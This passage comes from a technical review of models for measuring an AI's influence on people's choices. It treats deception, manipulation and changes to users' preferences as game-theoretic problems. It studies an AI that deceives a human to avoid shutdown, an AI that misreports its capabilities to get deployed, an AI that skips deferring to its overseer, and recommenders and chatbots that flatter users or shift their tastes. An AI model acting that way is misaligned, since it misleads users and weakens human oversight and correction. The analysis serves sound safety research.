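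Influence can fall and then rise as the person reasons more deeply. It is 1 at level 1, 0 at level 2, and 0.6 for a perfect reasoner who knows the AI's rule. The level-2 person relies on a guess about the AI, so they ignore even a policy that would be worth following.

Satisficing gives a range for the AI's influence instead of a single number. With ε = 0.1, a person who leans towards buying may buy a quarter of the time without advice, because each such purchase loses only 0.4 on average. The same person might follow an AI even if four in seven of the products it recommends are bad, which would raise sales to 0.7 and make the AI's influence 0.45. For a person who leans against buying, sales would be about 0.21 with advice and 0 without, so the influence would be about 0.21.

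An AI that misjudges the person has less influence than the table shows. If it uses the perfect reasoner's policy on someone with sensitivity 5, it makes a sale with probability 0.30 instead of 0.38. Feng and colleagues prove that, for a sender who cares only about the sale, a suitable policy designed for a perfect reasoner achieves at least half of the best possible sales, whatever the person's sensitivity. They show that no such guarantee exists if the sender's payoff also depends on the product.

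### How people respond to a leader's policy

Security researchers have tested several of these relations on people, because guards who plan for a perfectly rational attacker may plan badly for a real one. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) had 218 people play 2,960 games. Players chose one of eight doors, three of which had guards, and earned or lost money depending on their choice. Before choosing, they saw the guards' positions in 0, 5 or 20 earlier rounds, or read the exact probability of a guard at each door.

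One set of guard probabilities came from an algorithm then in use at Los Angeles airport, which assumed that attackers respond perfectly. In one payoff setting, only 12.5% of the players who had read the exact probabilities chose a door that was as good for the guards as the algorithm had predicted. The guards averaged −2.19 points, compared with a predicted 0.39. They averaged −0.33 under a rival method, which assumed that players settle for a good enough door and lean towards believing that all doors are equally guarded.

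The correction for beliefs helped even when players could see the exact probabilities. People may therefore fail to act on an AI's policy even when it is public, so a modeller should not assume that they best respond to it. But with different payoffs, where players' mistakes harmed the guards less, the algorithm that assumed perfect attackers did significantly better than the alternatives when players knew the probabilities. Pita and colleagues later found settings for their own method that outperformed that algorithm.

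Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, ran a similar game with 547 people and compared two logit models. In the standard model, players respond to expected value, while in the other they respond to a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty. They fitted the weights to 10 games and tested both models on 100 new payoff settings. The standard model's predictions were statistically consistent with players' choices in 8% of the settings, and the weighted model's in 51%. A version with five weights instead of three was consistent in 44%. A logit model with the wrong utility function can therefore describe people's choices poorly, and adding parameters doesn't necessarily help.

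They also tested 27 people who were serving or had served in Israeli military intelligence. The fitted sensitivity under the standard model was 0.91 for these experts and 0.77 for online workers. Payoffs ran from −10 to 10 points, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 1 and 5 used above. If the adviser's payoffs of ±1 stood for ±10 points, 0.77 would become 7.7. The experts were still far from perfect. A defence planned with the weighted model did better against them than one planned for perfect attackers in all 22 payoff settings, and the difference was significant in 19 of them.

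Including some noise in the model of a person's choices may matter more than knowing the noise's exact form. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) models deceptive defences for computer networks and finds that a defender who plans for logit errors does modestly better than one who plans for a perfect attacker, even when the attacker's true errors follow a bell curve. The paper traces the weakness of planning for a perfect attacker to ties between the attacker's options. Such ties also leave the adviser that recommends 3/7 of bad products vulnerable to small errors.

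### How people respond to AI advice

Security games show how people respond to stated risks, but not whether they discount a persuasive source. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using reasoning questions with two possible answers. Students answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four discussions, the AI was either always right or always wrong. Some students learned the correct answer after each discussion and others did not.

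In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint from it. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer.

| | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
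|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

A perfect reasoner who knew that the AI was always wrong would never switch, and a fully credulous one always would. The students moved towards the perfect reasoner when they had feedback, but without it the AI's record made no significant difference. Credulous acceptance doesn't fit well either, because it predicts the same response to a hint as to a conversation. The students seem to have responded to the AI's arguments as well as its claims, and the adviser example doesn't include arguments.

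Feedback protected people less on questions where they were unsure. In the first experiment, 61% of students adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question, one of those they had been least confident about, even after seeing the AI fail four times. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the figure was 89%. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance on such questions in the first experiment, so part of the 61% reflects chance. They also found that trust started high and fell with evidence of errors. The credulous model may therefore describe how people respond to a newly launched adviser more accurately at first than later on.

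Feedback also has to let people identify the source of an error. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. When results came only after a series of decisions, players often blamed the wrong adviser. In such a setting, a model in which customers abandon an AI after one bad purchase would be too optimistic.

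High trust does not guarantee influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, yet they gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant in the study, which had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

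This result is consistent with the one from the reasoning questions. Nobody had told the AI to push donations up or down, and when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The study measures the effect of ordinary advice, whereas the influence figures above are for the policy that shifts behaviour most. Dividing money also has no correct answer that the AI could seem to know. A modeller should therefore be cautious about using trust ratings, or results from factual questions, to set the person's credulity in a different kind of decision.

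### When the AI has to judge the person's rationality

An AI that learns what people want from their choices also needs a model of how they choose. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when that model is wrong. They gave simulated people known goals, used their choices to estimate their sensitivity (how strongly the goals influenced the choices), and then used that estimate to infer unknown goals from new choices. This worked almost as well as knowing the true sensitivity. When the simulated people's choices were very noisy, it worked much better than assuming a default sensitivity of 1.

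Overestimating sensitivity did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose an AI is 95% sure that a person dislikes bad products (utility −1 each) and gives a 5% chance that they enjoy them (utility +1 each). The person does dislike them, but mistakenly chooses to buy one despite knowing it is bad. Under the logit model, this purchase multiplies the AI's odds in favour of enjoyment by exp(λ), where λ is the sensitivity it assumes. The AI remains 87% sure that the person dislikes bad products if it assumes a sensitivity of 1, but only 11% sure if it assumes 5.

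Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when no good estimate of sensitivity is available, but this advice does not apply to measuring power. A regulator who assumed a sensitivity of 1 for customers whose true sensitivity was 5 would estimate the AI's influence on sales as 0.01 instead of 0.26.

Underestimating rationality can also make an AI less willing to defer to people. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider an AI whose utility is the same as the person's. It can carry out a plan or let the person decide whether to stop it. Suppose the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, and only the person knows which. Acting without asking is worth 0.4. Deferring to a perfect reasoner is worth 0.7, because the person stops every bad plan. If the person makes the right choice with probability s, deferring is worth

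0.7s − 0.3(1 − s) = s − 0.3

which is better than acting only if s is above 0.7. For a logit chooser, this requires a sensitivity above about 0.85. An AI that estimated the person's sensitivity at 0.5 would go ahead without asking, even if the person was in fact a perfect reasoner.

### The same choices, different goals

A modeller cannot determine both a person's goals and their rationality from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any goals, given a suitable way of choosing. Someone who buys good products and avoids bad ones may want good products and choose well, or may want bad products and always choose whatever least serves their goals. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because reversing both the goals and the way of choosing adds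 almost nothing to the length of the description.

This problem is more serious for judging harm than for measuring power. The two accounts predict the same purchases under every AI policy, so the AI's influence is the same in both. They differ on whether the purchases are good for the person. No record of behaviour can settle that, so the modeller has to make an assumption, for instance that people usually choose what is better for them.

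Other combinations of goals and rationality give different amounts of influence. In the next table, a good product is always worth +1. Without advice, all three people buy 12% of the time, so records of unadvised purchases cannot distinguish them.

| Sensitivity | Loss on a bad product | Purchases if the odds are even | AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29 | 24% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 0.26 |
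| 10 | 0.71 | 81% | 0.38 |

The third column shows how to separate them by offering each person a product that they know has an even chance of being good. The value of a good product has to stay fixed because a logit choice depends only on sensitivity multiplied by payoffs, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues set sensitivity to 1, and any difference in sensitivity shows up in the weights.

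Apparent noise in people's choices may also come from differences in their preferences. Feng and colleagues show that one logit chooser is equivalent to a population of perfect reasoners with different payoffs. If each customer buys only once, the records fit both descriptions. Repeating the offer to the same customers would help distinguish them, since someone with stable tastes should choose the same option each time, while a noisy chooser would sometimes switch.

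### Fitting the model and reporting the result

A modeller can choose among the relations in five steps:

1. **Measure choices without the AI.** Offer products with several stated chances of being good, and fit sensitivity and payoffs together. Paying people to pursue a known goal, as in the calibration that Ghosal and colleagues propose, makes it easier to separate the two.
2. **Measure trust in the AI separately.** Vary how often it recommends bad products and whether people learn the results. If purchases after "buy" stay the same as the advice gets worse, people are not discounting the source.
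3. **Test the model on situations left out of the fitting.** These should include whole AI policies, since an honest adviser's records fit a credulous person and a perfect reasoner equally well. Changes of scale need a test too. When Nguyen and colleagues moved from 8 targets to 24, refitting the weights improved their defence's record against a rival method from 8 significant wins and 3 losses to 11 wins and 1 loss.
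4. **Report a range.** Compute the AI's influence under every model that predicts the left-out situations about equally well, and give the lowest and highest values.
5. **Name the assumption that moves the result most.** Start from one model and change one assumption at a time.

In the adviser example, the starting model is a logit chooser with sensitivity 5, and the influence is 0.26. Lowering the sensitivity to 1 reduces the influence to 0.01, and removing the noise raises it to 0.6. Keeping the noise but making the person credulous raises it to 0.87. The assumption to state is therefore that customers discount the advice of an AI that earns a commission. An experiment that tells some customers about the commission would probably narrow the range of influence values more than a better estimate of their sensitivity would.

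## Separating influence through beliefs, incentives and options

A person modelled as a decision-maker chooses based on what they believe, what they would gain or lose from each action, and which actions are available. An AI that leaves their goals alone has to change at least one of these to change their choice, unless they are indifferent between actions. For example, telling customers about the AI's commission would change their beliefs but not the price or their other options, which an AI that runs a shop can also change.

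### Four ways to make the same sales

Suppose that in the adviser example, not buying means borrowing a similar product from a library. Borrowing is worth 0, as before, and doing without is worth −0.5. Without an AI everyone borrows, because buying without advice is worth −0.4. Each of these AIs raises the probability of a sale from 0 to 0.3:

- An honest AI says "buy" only when the product is good.
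- A lying AI, which customers believe to be honest, says "buy" for 3/7 of the bad products and none of the good ones.
- A discounting AI gives no advice but takes 0.5 off the price for a random 30% of customers, so buying is worth 0.1 to them.
- A restricting AI gives no advice but stops a random 30% of customers from borrowing. Buying is then better for them than doing without.

To find out whether the AI influenced the person through beliefs, incentives or options, the modeller undoes one change, leaves the other two inputs as the AI set them, and lets the person choose again. To undo a change in beliefs, the modeller deletes the arrow from the message to the purchase. To undo a change in incentives, the modeller restores the old payoffs, and to undo a change in options, the old list of actions.

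| AI | Sales with old beliefs | Sales with old prices | Sales with old options | Sales of bad products | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Lying | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Discounting | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Restricting | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.12 |

Dahl's measure gives all four AIs a power of 0.3 over sales. It distinguishes the honest AI from the lying one if the outcome measured is the sale of a bad product. But no record of purchases, however detailed, can distinguish the discounting AI from the restricting one, because in both cases a random 30% of customers buy regardless of quality and the rest borrow. The two AIs differ in what their customers gain and in what those customers would do if the old price or the library were restored. These tests identify the means of influence, which Dahl wanted a statement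 of power to include along with the amount.

The line between incentives and options depends partly on how the modeller sets up the game. Charging those customers a fee of 0.45 to borrow would lead to the same purchases and payoffs as closing the library to them. Only a customer who knew the product was bad would pay the fee.

### When the routes mix

An AI can change people's decisions by combining two routes of influence that have no effect separately. Suppose customers know that it recommends every good product and 60% of the bad ones. After a "buy" recommendation, the chance that the product is good is about 0.42 and buying is worth −0.17, so nobody buys. A discount of 0.2 without advice makes buying worth −0.2, so nobody buys. With both, buying after a "buy" recommendation is worth 0.03, and the probability of a sale is 0.72. Undoing either change removes all these sales, so a modeller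 who added the two losses would count the same sales twice. It is clearer to report what each change does alone and what they do together.

A discount can also carry information. If the AI takes 0.5 off bad products only, customers who know this will infer from the discount that the product is bad. Buying is then worth −0.5 to them, so they refuse. To measure the effect of the price alone, an experimenter can assign the discount by coin toss and tell the customers so.

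Threats mix beliefs and incentives in a similar way. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies influence between AI agents by how it affects the target's decision. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings, deception introduces false premises, and coercion threatens and imposes penalties. To study these separately, the researchers tell the influencing agent to use only one, and language models check the transcripts for violations. A claim counts as false if the scenario's documents contradict it. For coercion, the agent has tools that impose penalties, which system alerts report to the target.

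Coercion of this sort works through incentives, because the costs are real. An empty threat works through beliefs, even though it is about payoffs, and would fail if the target could see what the agent was able to do. Smith and colleagues add that an agent could combine deception with coercion to make the target think it has no alternative. This would change the target's beliefs about its options but leave the options the same.

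### Reasoning patterns in the diagram

A modeller can look for some of these routes before adding any numbers. In *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, Pfeffer and Gal (2007) prove that an agent in a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) has a reason to care which action it takes only if the diagram contains at least one of four patterns of paths. The proof assumes that agents ignore information that makes no difference to them.

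| Pattern | Why the agent cares | Example with an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Its action changes its own utility without going through anyone else's decision | The AI earns a fee for each message it displays |
| Manipulation | Its action changes another agent's payoffs, and so that agent's choice | An AI working for commission offers a discount |
| Signalling | Its action conveys something it knows and the other agent wants to know | An AI that shares the person's goal says "buy" for good products |
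| Revealing or denying | Its action determines whether the other agent learns something | An AI working for commission shows or hides a test report it cannot read |

"Manipulation" is a technical term here for influence through incentives, so it includes paying a fair wage. The signalling and revealing-or-denying patterns cover influence through beliefs. No pattern covers removing an option, because the list of actions is fixed, but a modeller can represent the removal as a large penalty for choosing that option, in which case it appears as manipulation.

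In the last example, the AI should show the report, because customers will then buy the 30% of products that are good instead of none. If 60% of products were good, customers would buy everything without the report, so the AI should hide it.

One action can fit several reasoning patterns. Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, describe an employer who makes two offers to a worker without knowing whether the worker is naturally diligent. A high first offer encourages effort, which is manipulation. But if the offer is so high that anyone would work hard, the employer learns little about the worker. With a moderate offer, the worker may do poor work in the first round, but the employer learns more before making the second offer.

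No pattern applies to the message of the AI adviser that works for commission. The message does not directly earn the adviser anything or change the person's payoffs, and the adviser does not care about quality. Antos and Pfeffer's algorithm therefore replaces the adviser's choice of message with a random draw. The person then has no reason to listen, which agrees with the earlier result that this adviser sells nothing.

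The simplification can also hide power. In a card game from Antos and Pfeffer (2008), *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games*, one player sees whether a card is high, medium or low and sends a message to a second player, who wins money for guessing the card. The first player gets $10 if the guess is high, $5 if it is medium and $1 if it is low, whatever the card is. The algorithm discards the message, but the game also has an equilibrium in which the first player always says "high" and the second always believes it. The second player loses nothing, since any guess is right a third of the time, and the first gets $10 instead of an average of $5.33. A modeller should therefore check whether anyone is indifferent between their options before simplifying the game.

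Pfeffer and Gal prove only that when a pattern is present, the agent cares about its decision under some probabilities and payoffs, so the patterns do not measure the size of an effect.

### Deception as a failure to signal the truth

The honest AI and the lying AI use the same route, so separating them requires another test. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, compare the target's behaviour with what the target would do if they could see the truth. At an equilibrium, a signaller has an incentive to deceive a target about a variable V if three conditions hold:

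1. Some policy that would be worse for the signaller, given the target's current rule, would change the target's decision, however the target best responded to it.
2. The signaller would have no such influence if the target could see V.
3. The target decides differently from how they would if they could see V.

In the main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not, and only the AI knows which. It can help humans or not, and a human then decides whether to shut it down. The AI gets 10 for staying on and −10 for being shut down. It also gets 1 for helping if aligned or not helping if unaligned, and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 for keeping an aligned AI on or shutting down an unaligned one, and −1 otherwise.

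In one equilibrium the AI always helps and the human never shuts it down. If the AI acted according to its type, or if the human could see the type, the human would shut it down half the time. In the second case, the AI's actions would make no difference. All three conditions hold, and the human's average payoff is 0 instead of 1.

This definition requires neither a lie nor an intention to mislead. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, an AI is rewarded for accurately predicting where a diamond is, so it gives precise coordinates that the human cannot interpret, and the human's ignorance is a side effect. The definition also covers an AI that hides a report it has not read, as in the test report example above when most products are good. Ward and colleagues consider this breadth useful for guaranteeing that a system is not deceptive in any way, but they also want more specific definitions.

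A truthful signaller is provably best for the target if the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision. Without that condition, true statements can harm the target. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) studies a cautious player who goes left or right and judges each direction by its worst outcome. Left gives this player a payoff of 0 or 2 and right gives 1 or 3, depending on what a second player does next. The cautious player therefore goes right, and the second player then chooses the outcome that gives the cautious player 3 and the second player 2.

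But suppose the second player truthfully says beforehand that after a left move they would choose the outcome worth 2 to the cautious player. The worst case on the left is now 2, so the cautious player goes left and gets 2, while the second player gets 3. The second player would have made that choice anyway, so the statement changes only what the cautious player knows. The statement works because the second player doesn't also reveal what they would choose after a right move. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that in a game where each side makes n two-way choices, the informed player needs at most n such disclosures to bring about any outcome that this method can produce. With ten choices each, ten true statements can be enough to select one outcome from about a million.

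### Inferring belief and intention from behaviour

Later work adds false belief and intention to the definition. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, infer both from behaviour:

- **Belief.** An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently on observing that it was false.
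- **Intention.** An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing a policy over some alternative. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to switch to the alternative.
- **Deception.** A signaller deceives a target about a statement if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the statement, and the signaller does not believe it.

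A war game illustrates this. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller scores 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only after a retreat. This gives the signaller an average of 2.9, compared with 2.8 if it retreated when weak. It defends when weak to prevent an attack, because if the target were certain not to attack, it would do better by retreating when weak (3 instead of 2.9). When the signaller is weak, the target falsely believes that it is strong, since the target leaves it alone as it would a strong signaller but would attack if it could see the weakness. By the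 behavioural test, the signaller does not itself believe that it is strong, because it defends whatever its strength.

A weakness of this test is that it treats accepting a gamble as believing that one will win. When the adviser publicly commits to recommending 3/7 of bad products, a customer who hears "buy" knows that the chance of a good product is one half, and buys. They would not buy if they saw that the product was bad, so under the definition they believe it is good. Whenever it is bad, the AI has therefore deceived them under the definition, even though they knew the AI's rule and judged the odds correctly.

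The modeller can separate this case from a lie by comparing the person's probabilities with those that follow from the AI's actual rule. After the committed adviser says "buy", both give a 0.5 chance that the product is good. The lying AI's customer is certain that the product is good, but under the AI's actual rule it is certain to be bad.

### Training an agent not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues trained signallers in the war game and in a betting game. In the betting game, a number is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The signaller sees the number and sends a report, which the target uses to bet on the number. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but with probability 0.1 it gains more if the target bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2).

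| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, highest reward | Deceptive, highest reward |
| Remove influence on the target during training | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but learns nothing |
| Check each new policy for deception (shielding) | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

Removing the signaller's influence through beliefs blocks honest messages as well as false ones. In the betting game, the signaller then has no reason to inform the target, who can only guess and is right a third of the time. The target would bet correctly every time with an honest signaller, and does so 90% of the time with the deceptive one. Shielding does better because it rejects a new policy only if the policy is deceptive.

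These results are a proof of concept. Sahbane and colleagues report whether each policy was deceptive and optimal, but give no scores. The shield needs a safe policy to start from and checks every possible situation, which may be impractical in larger games.

The experiments also keep the target's decision rule fixed, because deception is rare enough in these games for trust to remain the target's best policy. In the betting game, trust would no longer be best if the signaller had a reason to lie more than half the time. The target should then bet on the number before the one reported. A target with a fixed rule is a chance node, so these experiments do not show whether the methods work when the target can adapt.

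### When people have the wrong model of the AI

The incomplete-information MAIDs of Foxabbott and colleagues can represent a customer who is wrong about the AI. Suppose the customer is certain that the adviser is honest, while the AI works for commission and knows what the customer believes. Foxabbott and colleagues solve such games by recursive best response, starting with the simplest model that any agent holds:

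1. In the customer's model, the AI follows a fixed honest rule, so the customer's best response is to buy after "buy".
2. In the AI's model, the customer follows that rule, so the AI's best response is to say "buy" every time.
3. The modeller puts both rules into the real game. Every customer buys and gets −0.4 on average, although they expected 0.3.

Level-k reasoning works in a similar way, but here the agents can also disagree about the game itself, including its payoffs and who can see what.

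Foxabbott and colleagues argue that Nash equilibrium is a poor fit for these games. Their example is the AI that misunderstands a human's honesty test and therefore always reports low capabilities. It has high capabilities with probability 0.1, and its payoff is 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. It averages 0.8, but would have averaged 1 if it had reported honestly.

The human knows that the game the AI imagines is not the real one. A Nash equilibrium therefore allows the human to behave in any way in the imagined game, even randomly, because the human doesn't expect to be worse off for it. But the AI believes the imagined game is real, so it has no reason to expect a rational human to act randomly in it. Recursive best response removes this arbitrariness, which matters for measuring power because the AI's policy depends on how it expects people to respond.

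Most models of incomplete information assume that everyone starts from the same probabilities and then learns different things. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) developed an earlier framework for representing agents' mental models of one another. According to Foxabbott and colleagues, that framework also makes this assumption. A customer who is certain that a sales-driven adviser is honest does not fit it.

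An AI adviser can mislead a customer for longer if the customer is certain, rather than nearly certain, that it isn't sales-driven. Suppose a customer gives a 1% chance that the adviser is sales-driven, meaning it always says "buy", and does not find out whether the products are good. Each "buy" multiplies the odds that the adviser is sales-driven by 1/0.3. After four in a row, the customer's suspicion is about 55%, which is above the 3/7 threshold, so they ignore the fifth. A customer who starts at zero never becomes suspicious, however many times the AI says "buy". If they then discover that a product is bad, they have seen something that is impossible under their model. Bayes' rule is undefined in that case, so the modeller has to specify what the customer does next.

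Reasoning patterns can help someone who does not know whom to suspect. *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) extends the patterns to players who disagree about the game. Its example is an intelligence agency with either no traitors or exactly two. The patterns show which members could gain by misleading others and which information they would have a reason to falsify, without requiring exact payoffs. A customer could use the patterns in the same way to assess an AI adviser. An AI that earned a commission on only one brand would have a reason to misreport how that brand compares with its rivals, but not to misreport the delivery date if all the brands arrive on the same day.

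## When the AI changes what the person wants

In every version of the adviser example so far, the person's loss on a bad product has been 1, and only refunds have changed it. Suppose now that the AI runs a shopping feed full of cheap, disposable goods, and that people who spend time on it come to mind bad products less, so their felt loss falls from 1 to 0.2. As with the partial refund, buying with no message is then worth +0.16 to them, so they always buy.

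Unlike the refund, which returned money to the customer, the feed gives the person nothing back. Each purchase is still worth −0.4 by the preferences they had before seeing the feed.

A diagram with a fixed utility node gets this case wrong whichever loss the modeller enters. With a loss of 1, the model predicts no sales, and with a loss of 0.2, it predicts that a sale is certain, whether or not the AI is present. Both versions therefore put the AI's power over sales at 0, although the feed raised the probability of a sale from 0 to 1.

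An experiment can have the same flaw. A regulator who switched off the feed for a week would see no fall in sales, because the customers' tastes had already changed. The comparison has to start before customers are exposed to the feed, so a statement of the AI's power should include when the alternative begins.

### Preferences as part of the state

To represent changing preferences, the modeller adds a node θ_t for the person's preferences at each time t. In the adviser example, θ_t is the loss the person feels on a bad product. Arrows run into θ_{t+1} from θ_t and from the AI's action at time t, so the AI can lower this loss and the change can last. Arrows also run from θ_t to the person's payoff and to their decision, because people know their own preferences. The person is still a decision-maker who chooses the best action by their current preferences, but the AI's earlier actions may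 have changed those preferences.

This also extends the test for routes of influence to preferences. If the modeller sets θ back to 1 but leaves the person's beliefs, prices and options as the AI set them, sales fall from 1 to 0, so the feed affects sales by changing the person's preferences.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give a general form of this model:

(x_t+1, θ_t+1, b_t+1) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

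Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences, b their beliefs, a the AI's action, and m the design of the interaction, such as how the screen frames the options. Kanwal and Tran separate a from m because the AI's policy determines a, while designers and institutions determine m. In a feed, the choice of product would be part of a, and the endless scrolling part of m.

### Eight objectives for an AI that can change preferences

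When a person's preferences can change, it is unclear what an AI serving that person should maximise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this question by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. The standard model has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. The paper's dynamic-reward version adds a set Θ of possible preferences and a reward function R_θ for each. The transition probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s when the person has preferences θ, leads to state s′ and preferences θ′.

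Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by all the preferences the person could come to have. An AI influences someone's preferences if those preferences develop differently under its policy than they would if it did nothing. An objective gives the AI an incentive to influence preferences if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences them.

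In their main example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 beforehand, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he rates further exposure at +100. An AI that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will expose him despite the initial −100 if it has at least three steps in which to act.

The adviser example shows how much the choice of objective matters. Suppose the AI cannot tell good products from bad. If it runs the feed on the person's first visit, they buy nothing on that visit and then have nine chances to buy. Buying all nine times is worth 9 × 0.16 = 1.44 by their new preferences and 9 × (−0.4) = −3.6 by their old ones. Without the feed, the total is 0. The table applies the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

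| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Run the feed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Yes | Favours moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Yes | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | No | Can stop people from changing their minds |
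| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | No | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the AI may not alter how they evolve | No | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Indifferent | Some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | The designer has to justify the choice |
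| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | No | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every possible set of preferences. Among such policies, it picks one for which any alternative that is better under some preferences is worse under others.

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use several of these objectives without meaning to. Recommenders that learn to maximise long-term engagement come close to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then get higher ratings by flattering the rater or hiding information.

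Looking further ahead gives an AI more reason to influence people in some ways. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with two sets of preferences, that an AI maximising real-time reward will change someone's preferences if doing so raises their long-run average satisfaction and the horizon is long enough. If the feed annoyed people enough to lower their satisfaction by 3 at the start, 19 later purchases that each added 0.16 would still outweigh that loss. But a short horizon also causes problems, because a recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait and ignore the later loss of trust.

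Judging everything by the person's initial preferences can go wrong in two ways. First, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, the AI will work to keep him one. Second, suppose Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is then unhappy at every step.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the most natural way to write a single utility function over both current preferences and outcomes is equivalent to using real-time reward, so it doesn't let a modeller avoid the choice. In the adviser example, this function would count the nine purchases as a gain of 1.44. The model would predict the purchases correctly, but the modeller would have assumed, without argument, that the feed was good for the person.

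The structure of the model cannot settle the question either. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer that nudges a woman called Diana to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when she is tired but welcomes them once she has energy. Her example has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories.

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and they say that inaction always satisfies it. The second claim is too strong, because inaction always passes the first part of the test but fails the second if some other acceptable policy is better. For example, an adviser that knew each product's quality could give honest advice, worth 0.3 per product by both the old and the new preferences, so silence would fail the test.

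Kanwal and Tran propose letting the AI pursue the person's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit caps the conflict among the person's short-term wants, goals and deeper values. Another caps how much the person would regret what happened, judged by their final preferences. The feed easily stays within the regret limit, because the person ends up minding bad products less and is pleased with the nine purchases. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, and their proposal would have to rely on those to prevent a case like this.

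### A recommender that shifts its users' tastes

The earlier recommender study by Carroll and colleagues (2022) tested two of these standards on simulated users. It represents each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. The closer an item is to a user's preferences, the more it engages the user. Users usually pick the items they like best, but they choose more consistently when their preferences are near certain directions, especially 270°. A recommender can therefore increase engagement by shifting users' preferences from about 130°, where they start, to near 270°.

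These users partly choose their own tastes. At each step they form a belief about what the recommender will show next, then shift towards preferences that such content would satisfy. They weigh this against how engaging they would find the content under their current preferences.

Carroll and colleagues listed two ways a user's preferences could develop that they considered fairly safe, rather than trying to define a bad shift. They then measured how well the recommendations would have suited a user whose preferences had developed in each way. In the first, the user keeps their initial preferences. In the second, the preferences evolve as they would under a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The table gives average total scores over 1,000 simulated runs for systems trained directly on the simulated users. The penalised systems were trained to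 maximise all three scores with equal weight.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
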